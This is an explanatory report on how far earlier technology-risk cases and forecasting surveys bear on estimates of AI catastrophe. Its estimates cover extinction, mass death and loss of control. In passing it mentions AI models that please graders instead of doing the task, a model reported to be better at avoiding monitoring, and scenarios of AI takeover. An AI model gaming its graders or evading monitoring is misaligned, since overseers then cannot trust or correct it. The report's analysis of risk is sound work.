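# How far earlier technology risk cases transfer to estimating AI catastrophe

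## The earlier cases and the AI estimates in dispute

Several times since the 1940s, scientists have had to judge in advance whether a new technology might cause an unprecedented disaster. Physicists did so before the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and again around 2000, before switching on heavy-ion colliders, which smash atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Biologists did so in the early 1970s, after they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. People who estimate the danger from artificial intelligence often cite these cases, some to argue that such fears come to nothing and others to argue that experts underestimate danger.

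In this report, an AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity or ends human control of the future. Extinction is the extreme case. Informed people put the probability of such a catastrophe anywhere from a small fraction of one percent to near certainty. Whether an earlier case should raise or lower one of these estimates depends first on what the estimate measures.

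### What the probabilities mean

"A 3% chance of extinction by 2100" expresses a degree of belief, not a frequency, because humanity can go extinct at most once. The person who gives this estimate is about as confident of extinction as of drawing a black ball from an urn with three black balls and ninety-seven white ones. Anyone can check a forecaster's 30% chances of rain by counting how many of the days with that forecast were wet, but there is only one twenty-first century to check an extinction estimate against. If people are still around in 2101, that will refute neither the 3% nor a rival estimate of 0.3%.

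Degrees of belief still have to be consistent with one another. Extinction, for example, cannot be more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity, since anything that kills everyone also kills a tenth. Degrees of belief should also change in response to relevant evidence, and earlier cases such as the bomb or the collider can affect them only by providing it.

Forecasters have asked about several different events, and people often repeat the figures without saying which event they refer to. Extinction usually means that nobody, or almost nobody, survives. Mass death usually means that more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Loss of control might leave humanity alive and healthy but with no further say in its future, which a count of deaths would miss. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul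 Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He gave no number and did not predict that everyone would die.

The best-known example of this confusion is an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as giving a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation as a whole. That wording includes many outcomes less severe than extinction. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades.

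### Why AI is hard to inspect

An engineer can estimate the odds that a pump will fail by listing its parts from the drawings and looking up how often each one breaks. The developers of a large AI model have no such drawings. They train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, by repeatedly comparing its output with a target (such as the next word of a text, or an answer that a grader would reward) and shifting the numbers slightly to bring the output closer. After enough of these steps the network can write software or prove theorems, but nobody chose the numbers and none of them is labelled. If the model has picked up an unwanted tendency, such as pleasing the grader instead of doing the task, a reviewer can't find it in a line of code. Developers learn what a model does mainly by testing it and watching it work, with partial help from methods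 for reading its internals. Watching may be getting harder, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performs better than earlier models and is also better at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Correcting the problems that tests reveal is also imprecise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, as saying that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

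### The estimates

The usual starting point is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in AI or other dangers, or superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. They worked in teams, argued, and wrote out their reasons. No one can score a forecast for 2100 today, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring.

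Rose Hadshar reported with the institute that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The organisers defined extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. The much-quoted 3% rests on a small group, since only 29 AI experts answered the question, compared with 88 superforecasters. The spread within each group matters as much as the gap between them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay arguing that such estimates lack an adequate basis, shows that the middle half of the AI experts gave figures from 0.25% to 12%. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, and their bottom quartile was too close to zero to read on the chart. At least a quarter of the AI experts therefore gave a lower estimate than the median superforecaster.

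Differing expectations about how soon powerful AI would arrive explain little of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts. In a follow-up questionnaire, the organisers told participants to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still six times the superforecasters' under the shared assumption, down from about nine times without it.

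The tournament also shows that the ranking of AI and nuclear weapons depends on the event being forecast. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 2.13% for AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. A writer could therefore cite accurate figures from the same forecasters to present AI as either the lesser or the greater threat.

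Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of the superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of the AI experts, a group of five people. These are not necessarily the better forecasts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters would say, perhaps because they belong to a small community whose members have talked to each other a lot.

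Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later exercise that brought together 22 people from the two camps, selected because they disagreed. The concerned side, all domain experts, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. These figures show how far apart serious people can be, but are little guide to how many hold each view.

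The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a broader group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced the panel, with 339 experts, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Individual panelists are very uncertain in their forecasts about AI in general, and they disagree with each other to roughly the same degree. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about catastrophe, specifically mass death rather than extinction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

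Since September 2026 the institute has also kept a running forecast from four of the most capable AI models. Their medians are comparable to the human ones because all of these forecasts concern roughly the same event, AI causing the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
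| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 2022 and 2026 expert groups consisted of different people, so the drop from 12% to 5% does not show that anyone became less worried. The difference between the slow and rapid progress scenarios is more informative. Under rapid progress, the panel's figure for 2050 or 2100 is five times as high, and its figure for 2030 is about twelve times as high. For someone who thinks rapid progress is already under way, the fifth row gives the panel's opinion. The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention, since one model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark in July 2026. But these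 forecasts are hardly independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing that very likely includes this debate. They also vary, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050 by the institute's count.

Surveys reach more people than panels do, but each person spends less time thinking. The survey that commentators quote most is by Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording combines extinction with loss of control and sets no date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 participants who answered that question. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.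 Before the public event in the paper's title, held at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction, so they were not a random sample. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported the answers of 241 AI models to the question from the 2023 survey.

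The wording of a question can change risk estimates by orders of magnitude. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two formats. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered as "1 in X", with some everyday odds for comparison, gave a median 750,000 times lower, or about one in 15 million. Most people have little feel for small probabilities, and a percentage scale encourages answers near whole numbers. Panels of practised forecasters should be less affected, though nobody has shown that they are immune.

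The estimates also depend on the threshold for "catastrophic." *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. For 18 of these risks, the experts saw a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. That is compatible with the panel's much lower figure of 0.3% by 2030 because a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The panel's own estimates were also much higher for a lower threshold. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. On this question, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts, at 70%.

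Some surveys don't collect probability estimates. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "our survey suggests not". Answers to an open question like this show what comes to mind first, so a researcher could name misinformation and still, if pressed, put the probability of extinction at 5%.

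Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI "could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade". His estimate is far above those of the panels. The AI experts of 2022 gave extinction a median probability of 1.1% by 2050, more than a decade beyond the end of his forecast period. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arising once AI systems improve their own successors. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put extinction at 10% or more, a level he called "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing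 self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Other individuals' estimates are much higher or lower. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who considers a powerful AI built with current techniques "roughly certain to kill everybody", and two self-described optimists who put a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

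### The earlier cases

Most of the comparisons come from six episodes. In four of them, people feared global harm. The other two, nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle, threatened far fewer people, but they are included because experts estimated their risks and later events tested those estimates.

| Case | Feared event | Who judged it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–45 | One atomic bomb sets the air alight and ends life on Earth | Physicists of the Manhattan Project, in secret | The first test, in July 1945, ignited nothing beyond the bomb |
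| Recombinant DNA, 1973–75 | Altered bacteria escape and spread disease | Biologists under Paul Berg, then a conference at Asilomar, California | Work paused, then resumed under rules that later loosened; no such epidemic |
| Nuclear reactors, from the 1950s | A core melts and releases radiation | Government regulators and nuclear engineers | Meltdowns at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) |
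| Space Shuttle, 1981–2011 | Loss of the vehicle and its crew | NASA's managers and engineers, who disagreed | Two of 135 flights killed their crews, in 1986 and 2003 |
| Colliders, from 1999 | A collision creates matter or a black hole that destroys the Earth | Physicists, at the laboratories' request | The machines have run for years without harm |
| Laboratory-enhanced influenza, from 2011 | A bird flu strain made to spread between mammals causes a pandemic | Virologists, their funders and a US biosecurity board | Researchers and then the US government paused work; no known pandemic from it |

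People who think that fears about AI will fade point to the last column. The atmosphere did not burn, and Hans Bethe, who had led the bomb project's theoretical division, said in 1976 that ignition had never been a matter of probabilities and was "simply impossible". Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks" of recombinant DNA. On this reading, the earlier alarms were false, clever people can always imagine a route to disaster, and the AI estimates are the latest example. Berg only partly supports this reading, however, because he still defended the decision to be cautious. In the same remark, which AI Impacts quotes, he added that the biologists had no data to decide on and that prudence had been sensible.

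People who fear that experts underrate danger point to who made the estimates. Officials had put the odds of a serious reactor accident or the loss of a Shuttle very low, and both happened. Nothing went wrong in the collider case, but the physicist Adrian Kent thought the safety assurances were inadequate. One team had described an upper bound of about two in a hundred million on the chance of disaster as "safe and stringent". Kent calculated that a risk of that order, applied to the world's population, meant 120 expected deaths over ten years of operation, and he noted that nobody would allow an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He wanted society to set the acceptable limit beforehand, with advice from experts who had no stake in the collider. His objection concerns who decides whether a risk is small enough, and it leaves open whether the collider was ever dangerous.

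The claim that earlier reassurances were false is strictly true only of the reactors and the Shuttle, where the accidents left plenty of people alive to investigate them. The claim that earlier alarms were false is based on the four global fears. None of these has come true, although the influenza research could still cause the outbreak its critics feared.

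## What a past case can say about a new probability

People use the earlier cases as evidence about AI in different ways. Some count how often feared disasters came true and apply that frequency to AI. Some argue that whatever caused or prevented a past disaster will operate again. Others ask whether experts in the position of those who estimated the earlier risks tend to judge danger well.

A past case can help readers judge how far to trust experts, even when it is no guide to how often a new technology will fail or why. NASA lost two Space Shuttles in 135 flights, but that 1.5% loss rate can't be used as the probability of an AI catastrophe, and an AI model has no fuel tank or heat shield that could fail. The managers' mistake is more likely to carry over. They thought their own vehicle was far safer than it was, and they had a launch schedule to keep. AI developers also judge the safety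 of their own products with deadlines to meet, so the Shuttle case is relevant to how far their judgment should be trusted.

That inference holds only if the people and circumstances in the two cases are alike in whatever led to the error. A few famous failures can't show how often such experts are wrong, because safety estimates that hold up rarely become famous.

### Which similarities count

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that, like the Earth, the other planets orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they had living creatures too. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. Mountains on Earth catch the early sun this way, so he inferred that the moon had mountains, and he made a reasonable estimate of their height. Galileo's one similarity was enough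 because light and shadow work the same way on the moon as on Earth, whereas Reid listed more similarities but had no reason to think that any of them produced life.

Both examples appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), which also explains the usual vocabulary. John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between two cases the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the earlier case that may or may not have a counterpart in the new one. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed conditions for inferring that the new case shares a feature of the earlier one. The known similarities must be causally connected to that feature in the earlier case, and no known difference may remove an essential part of the connection. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were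 a fluid, then discovered that heat is not conserved. Hesse held that this discovery made the analogy unacceptable.

Biologists feared recombinant DNA and no epidemic followed, but this doesn't show that fears about AI will also come to nothing. The positive analogy between the two cases includes a powerful new technique, worried practitioners, very little data and a call for a pause. But worry and lack of data didn't make the bacteria harmless. They were harmless because of their biology and the way laboratories handled them, which AI models don't share, so the argument fails Hesse's conditions. The opposite argument, that AI will go wrong because reactors melted down, also fails unless someone can name a cause that reactors and AI have in common.

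The encyclopedia treats these conditions as a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. His prediction was a good one even though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed rods. However, Franklin followed his list with "Let the experiment be made", and nobody can test an analogy about human extinction that way.

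An analogy can also support the more modest claim that an idea deserves investigation, without making the idea probable to any particular degree. According to the encyclopedia, these two kinds of plausibility are hard to translate into each other. The earlier cases give good grounds for examining both experts' warnings about AI and their reassurances, but a specific estimate, such as a 5% risk, needs a further source.

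### The reference class problem

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past events being counted, so it depends on which class is chosen. An insurer can charge young men more without knowing why they crash cars, but it still has to choose a reference class. A driver may belong to one class by age, another by city and another by type of car, each with its own accident rate.

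For AI, the base rate depends greatly on which past cases are used for comparison. AI is an invention, and no invention has killed everyone. AI may also become more intelligent than people, and many animal species died out after a more intelligent species arrived. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first gives a much lower base rate for catastrophe.

The philosopher Alan Hájek's work implies that the choice of reference class matters even if an estimate of AI risk is only a degree of belief. Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as an objection to defining probability as frequency, but *The reference class problem is your problem too* finds versions of it in the other main interpretations, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan 2023) makes a related point about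 medicine, in response to Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors interpret probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan argues that Fuller has misidentified the difficulty, which is to decide which objective considerations should shape the belief.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone predicting many individual outcomes at once, but cannot solve it for any single outcome. That limit applies to estimating the probability of AI catastrophe, which is a single outcome.

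### The argument that the numbers are only guesses

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think no reference class is good enough for estimating AI existential risk. Their July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, starts from the principle that when a state restricts people's freedom, it owes them reasons they could accept. If a probability is part of the reason, the forecaster has to be able to explain where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can do this by induction from past events, by deduction from a theory, or by pointing to a record of good judgment, and that none of these works for AI.

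Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class of similar past events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing one always involves intuition and that the problem is one of degree. They suggest that for car accidents, a different dataset might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder, but still manageable. No country had left the euro by 2015, but forecasters estimating whether Greece would leave could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

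Deducing a new probability requires a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics then gives a rough size at which the dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. With AI, the unknowns concern technical progress and governance, for which nobody has a comparable model.

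That leaves personal judgment, which people might trust if the forecaster had been right before. The essay argues that a track record cannot show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. In its example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same except that she never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and there only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead under the logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

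They also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side. They advise governments to reject policies that are attractive only if the risk is high, notably restrictions on AI development, and to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

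### Replies to the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that forecasters have no tested method for deriving these numbers. By their account, even the participants in the 2022 tournament, who spent months on the questions, mostly gave reasons anyone might give, such as an AI taking over critical systems by persuading their operators. But without such a method, nobody can derive an estimate of 0.01% any more than one of 10%. A commenter on their essay raised this objection to its claim that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). That claim is also a forecast about AI catastrophe, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts the essay rejects.

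Underestimates are also hard to detect from a track record. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of one in a million to events that happen one time in ten thousand. She could forecast a thousand such events and still have a 90% chance that none of them occurred. The infinite penalty for forecasting a probability of zero deters nobody until an event occurs, and after extinction nobody would be left to impose it.

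Narayanan and Kapoor address this asymmetry in a footnote to their essay. They argue that people who use high estimates to justify restricting others' freedom carry the burden of proof, and they leave possible underestimation out of the discussion. This may be a good principle of legitimate government, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Under a rival principle, people whom a company's model might kill could also demand a justification, because they never agreed to the risk. Adrian Kent made this kind of complaint about the collider.

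Defenders of forecasting reply, more practically, that someone who declines to give a number still acts on a belief about the risk. That person may call the risk "negligible", which one listener might take to mean one in a thousand and another one in a billion. Stating a probability exposes the disagreement. It also lets people track how opinion changes and ask what evidence would change it further. These are good reasons to state a probability, but stating one doesn't make it more accurate.

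Evidence does not always bring rival estimates closer together. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes this argument using Bayes' rule, under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% per year and another puts it at 0.01%. A year without catastrophe had a probability of 99% on the first view and 99.99% on the second, so it favours the second only slightly. News can even move the two estimates further apart. If a new model finds a large number of security flaws, the first person may raise their estimate because they conclude that AI capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, while the second may lower theirs because they now expect governments to regulate.

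The essay's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter is too strong. At a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, humanity would have about one chance in 23,000 of lasting that long. The claim is more defensible for someone who expects danger only above some level of AI capability. She would expect safe years below that level anyway, so they give her no reason to lower her estimate.

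Narayanan and Kapoor have since written at greater length and have kept to their position. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe what they regard as the median outcome and write that they "have not tried to quantify probabilities". According to the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of that essay, they still contrast AI risk estimates with the data that insurers use to set prices. They recommend research to reduce uncertainty, and resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm. However, the risk of disaster could be high even if they are right about the median outcome, since a catastrophe with a 40% probability would still not be the median. They also seem fairly definite about the danger, although they decline to estimate it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same work, Narayanan answers the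 question of how prepared society is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track".

Calling AI a normal technology means choosing a reference class for it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the causal assumptions behind that choice, namely that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can make AI safe enough by controlling it without also aligning it. If these assumptions are wrong, the history of electricity or the car is a poor guide to AI, and adding more inventions to the reference class would not fix that.

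### What different reference classes imply

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff took the opposite approach to Narayanan and Kapoor and worked out what the available reference classes would imply. He did so because forecasting research finds that people who start from the frequency of similar events tend to do better than people who reason only from the details of the case. He acknowledged the objection that each side will pick the class it likes, but replied that some classes are more plausible than others and that it is useful to see which class a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number.

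He looked for classes of past events to which the arrival of superhuman AI could reasonably belong, and gathered several measures for each. He got a figure for human extinction from five of the classes. The table shows his results for the first fifty years of superhuman AI, so they assume that someone builds it. He meant them as starting points to adjust, not as forecasts.

| Reference class | What he measured | Lowest | Highest | Weighted mean |
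|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable one | Share that died out | 0 | 67% | 6.69% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Extinctions caused (none), combined with a prior | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.29% |
| AI systems so far | Deaths in reported incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0 | 0.104% | 0.072% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risk from asteroids, engineered diseases and others | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

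Freitas-Groff weighted the classes by how informative he found them, with the most weight on species, then known threats, and much less on the rest. The overall figure differs by a factor of more than a hundred between two standard ways of averaging. The ordinary weighted mean is about 4%, while the geometric mean, which very small entries pull down much further, is about 0.03%.

The species figure, the highest of the five, depends on what counts as a "more capable species". About half of all species of megafauna, the very large animals such as mammoths, went extinct shortly after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused. Dividing the 50% by eight gives 6.25% for an average great ape, and dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. The study's mean of 6.69% includes all three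 figures, along with others such as the effect of introduced mammals on island birds. A later passage gives the mean as 8.24%.

This class also needs a causal argument. Hunting and disease killed many of those animals, and Freitas-Groff accepts that AI might not work that way. He sees both as examples of a species expanding without regard for its neighbours, which AI could also do. If anything, he thinks the figure is too low, because AI might improve itself. But he also notes that people may get to design the AI, which would favour humanity.

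The class of known threats includes only dangers that have an estimate with some empirical basis. The highest estimate is for bioterrorism. Extrapolating from the size of past attacks gives a chance of about 1.1 in 100,000 per year that an attack kills eight billion people, or 0.056% over fifty years. Freitas-Groff expects this class to understate the danger from AI, because killing everyone by accident is hard and a system that pursues goals might do it more easily. The figure could also be too high for AI, because the known threats have passed scrutiny that the argument for AI risk has not.

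He puts little trust in the figures from existing AI systems and consumer products. Very few reported AI incidents involved deaths, and none of the statistical curves he tried fitted the data. More than half of US car models face a recall within fifty years, but a faulty car part is not much like an AI with the wrong goals.

The study also estimates that superhuman AI would control a mean of roughly 16% to 26% of humanity's resources, drawing on comparisons such as the share of wealth that governments and companies hold. That share is not the probability that people lose control of the future, because AI could manage a quarter of the economy on their behalf. Freitas-Groff says that takeover, as he defines it, could increase human potential.

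### Zero disasters in how many cases?

A record of zero disasters doesn't imply a probability of zero, just as a new driver's first seven trips without a crash don't prove that he will never have one. People who say that earlier fears came to nothing are usually thinking of threatening inventions. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story that ended in something like extinction. None of them had led to that outcome.

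To get from the record to a probability, we need a prior, which describes what we believed about the rate of disasters before looking at the record. Freitas-Groff used the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard choice for assuming very little. It covers every rate from 0 to 100%, with extra weight near both ends, and its average is 50%. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and there are k disasters in n cases, the average of the updated belief is (a + k)/(a + b + n). With Freitas-Groff's prior and no disasters, this becomes 0.5/(n + 1).

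Seven cases without a disaster therefore give 0.5/8, or 6.25%, and eighty give 0.5/81, or about 0.6%. These two figures span nearly all of Freitas-Groff's range, which comes from counting the same history in different ways. He got 0.61%, which implies about 81 cases, by counting each threatening invention separately. Grouping the inventions into distinct categories gave him 5%, which implies nine. He got 6.33%, which implies about seven, by taking the share of today's emerging technologies that come with plausible claims of extinction risk and applying it to the past. Splitting nuclear weapons into several inventions lowers the estimated risk from AI without changing the actual risk.

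The prior matters even more than the count. The next table keeps the record at zero disasters and changes only the starting belief.

| Prior | Average before any cases | After 7 cases | After 80 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.25% | 0.62% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.93% | 0.56% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.125% | 0.012% |

The last two rows both start at 1%. Beta(1, 99) suits someone who is fairly confident that the rate is somewhere near 1%, and seven cases without a catastrophe barely change her estimate. Beta(0.01, 0.99) suits someone who thinks such technologies are almost certainly all harmless, with a small chance that they are all deadly, so the first few cases without a catastrophe largely settle the question for him. The answers in the table differ by a factor of 900, although every row assumes the same history.

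Even without a prior, we can use the record to rule out some rates of catastrophe. Freitas-Groff calculated how high the rate per case would have to be for an unbroken run of survival to have less than a 1% chance. The answer is about 5.5% for 81 cases and about 48% for seven. Seven scares that came to nothing therefore show only that such a technology probably has less than about a one-in-two chance of ending the world, and few people thought the chance was that high.

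All of these calculations treat the inventions as repeated draws with the same unknown risk. Bethe's remark that atmospheric ignition was "simply impossible" suggests that at least one of them carried no risk of the feared kind, for reasons specific to nuclear physics. If so, its harmless outcome is no evidence about technologies to which those reasons don't apply. Other cases are still unresolved. AI Impacts lists the dispute over sending radio messages to possible extraterrestrials, which some scientists fear could attract hostile attention. If they are right, the harm might not arrive for a very long time, so it would be premature to count this case as harmless.

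### Why no record contains an extinction

Another reason to be careful with the zero is that if an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to count it. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion in the evidence that occurs because only survivors can examine it. People disagree about how much this effect reduces the record's value as evidence.

Suppose that eighty technologies each had a 10% chance of killing everyone, or that each had a 0.1% chance. Humanity would survive all eighty with a probability of about 0.02% in the first case and 92% in the second. At face value, then, survival favours the lower risk by more than 4,000 to one. Some people object that survival can't favour either hypothesis, because anybody who checks will find that humanity survived, whichever risk is the true one.

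Others argue that survival can be evidence of low risk. In a standard example, a prisoner is still alive after a firing squad of expert marksmen shoots at him. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Whether survival counts as evidence depends largely on what we take as given. If we consider everyone who might have existed under either hypothesis, more of them are alive to look back in low-risk worlds, so survival is evidence of low risk. If we take it as given that someone is looking back, that person has survived under either hypothesis, so survival favours neither. Philosophers have not settled which approach is correct.

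The dispute matters less for recent man-made risks, since Freitas-Groff observes that the effect should be weaker for them than for natural risks, which people have had to survive for a very long time. If seven modern technologies had each carried a 1% risk of extinction, 93% of such worlds would have survived, so survivors would get a nearly fair view of the danger. But this assumes that the risks were small. If each risk had been 50%, fewer than 1% of worlds would have survived, and their inhabitants would have the same record of no extinctions. The effect therefore most weakens survival as evidence against high risks, which are the ones a sceptic about AI risk would most like to rule out.

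This selection effect hides much less about events short of extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, so the absence of one from the history of technology is evidence about how likely such disasters are. The record is therefore more informative about the mass-death questions that forecasters answer than about extinction. In the collider case, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a way to correct for the effect.

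The selection effect removes the reassurance that the past record seems to give about AI risk, but it doesn't make the risk higher than we thought before seeing that record. Someone who fully accepts the effect should return to her earlier estimate. Under the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, that estimate is a 50% chance of extinction from each threatening invention, which hardly anyone believes. This is a reason to doubt that the prior describes what people believe, and to look for evidence about AI itself.

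### When an alarm counts as false

Warnings about technology are another possible reference class. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* and Allan Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* both examine such warnings, mainly about harm to health or the environment. These hazards are easier to judge afterwards than extinction because researchers can count the people who became ill. But any tally depends on which warnings are included and what counts as a false one. If regulators act on a warning and no harm follows, the action may have prevented the harm, or the danger may never have existed. And a warning that an event has a 5% chance of happening isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen.

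Recombinant DNA is a famous example, but it is still hard to classify. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues combined DNA from a virus that causes cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the result into living *E. coli*, but gave up the plan when other biologists persuaded him that the bacteria might escape. The US National Academy of Sciences then set up a committee chaired by Berg, which in 1974 asked scientists everywhere to stop certain kinds of experiment. Many biologists disagreed, but they complied. The Asilomar conference the following year let most of the work resume under strict guidelines and ruled out experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxic genes. The National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of funding.

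Berg spoke in 2007 of overestimating the risks, but AI Impacts also quotes him as saying in 2015 that the committee's members had really believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", and that nobody could say the risk was zero. If so, they roughly expected the harmless outcome, and paused the work because they could not exclude a small chance of something terrible. It would then be wrong to cite them as experts who predicted a disaster that never happened.

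The rules also make the safety record harder to interpret. The guidelines prohibited the most dangerous experiments, so the first years without trouble show only that restricted research was safe. Regulators later relaxed many of the rules, and the work remained mostly safe. This is better evidence and a strong reason to think that the original danger was small, but it doesn't show whether the experiments that nobody ever performed would have been safe.

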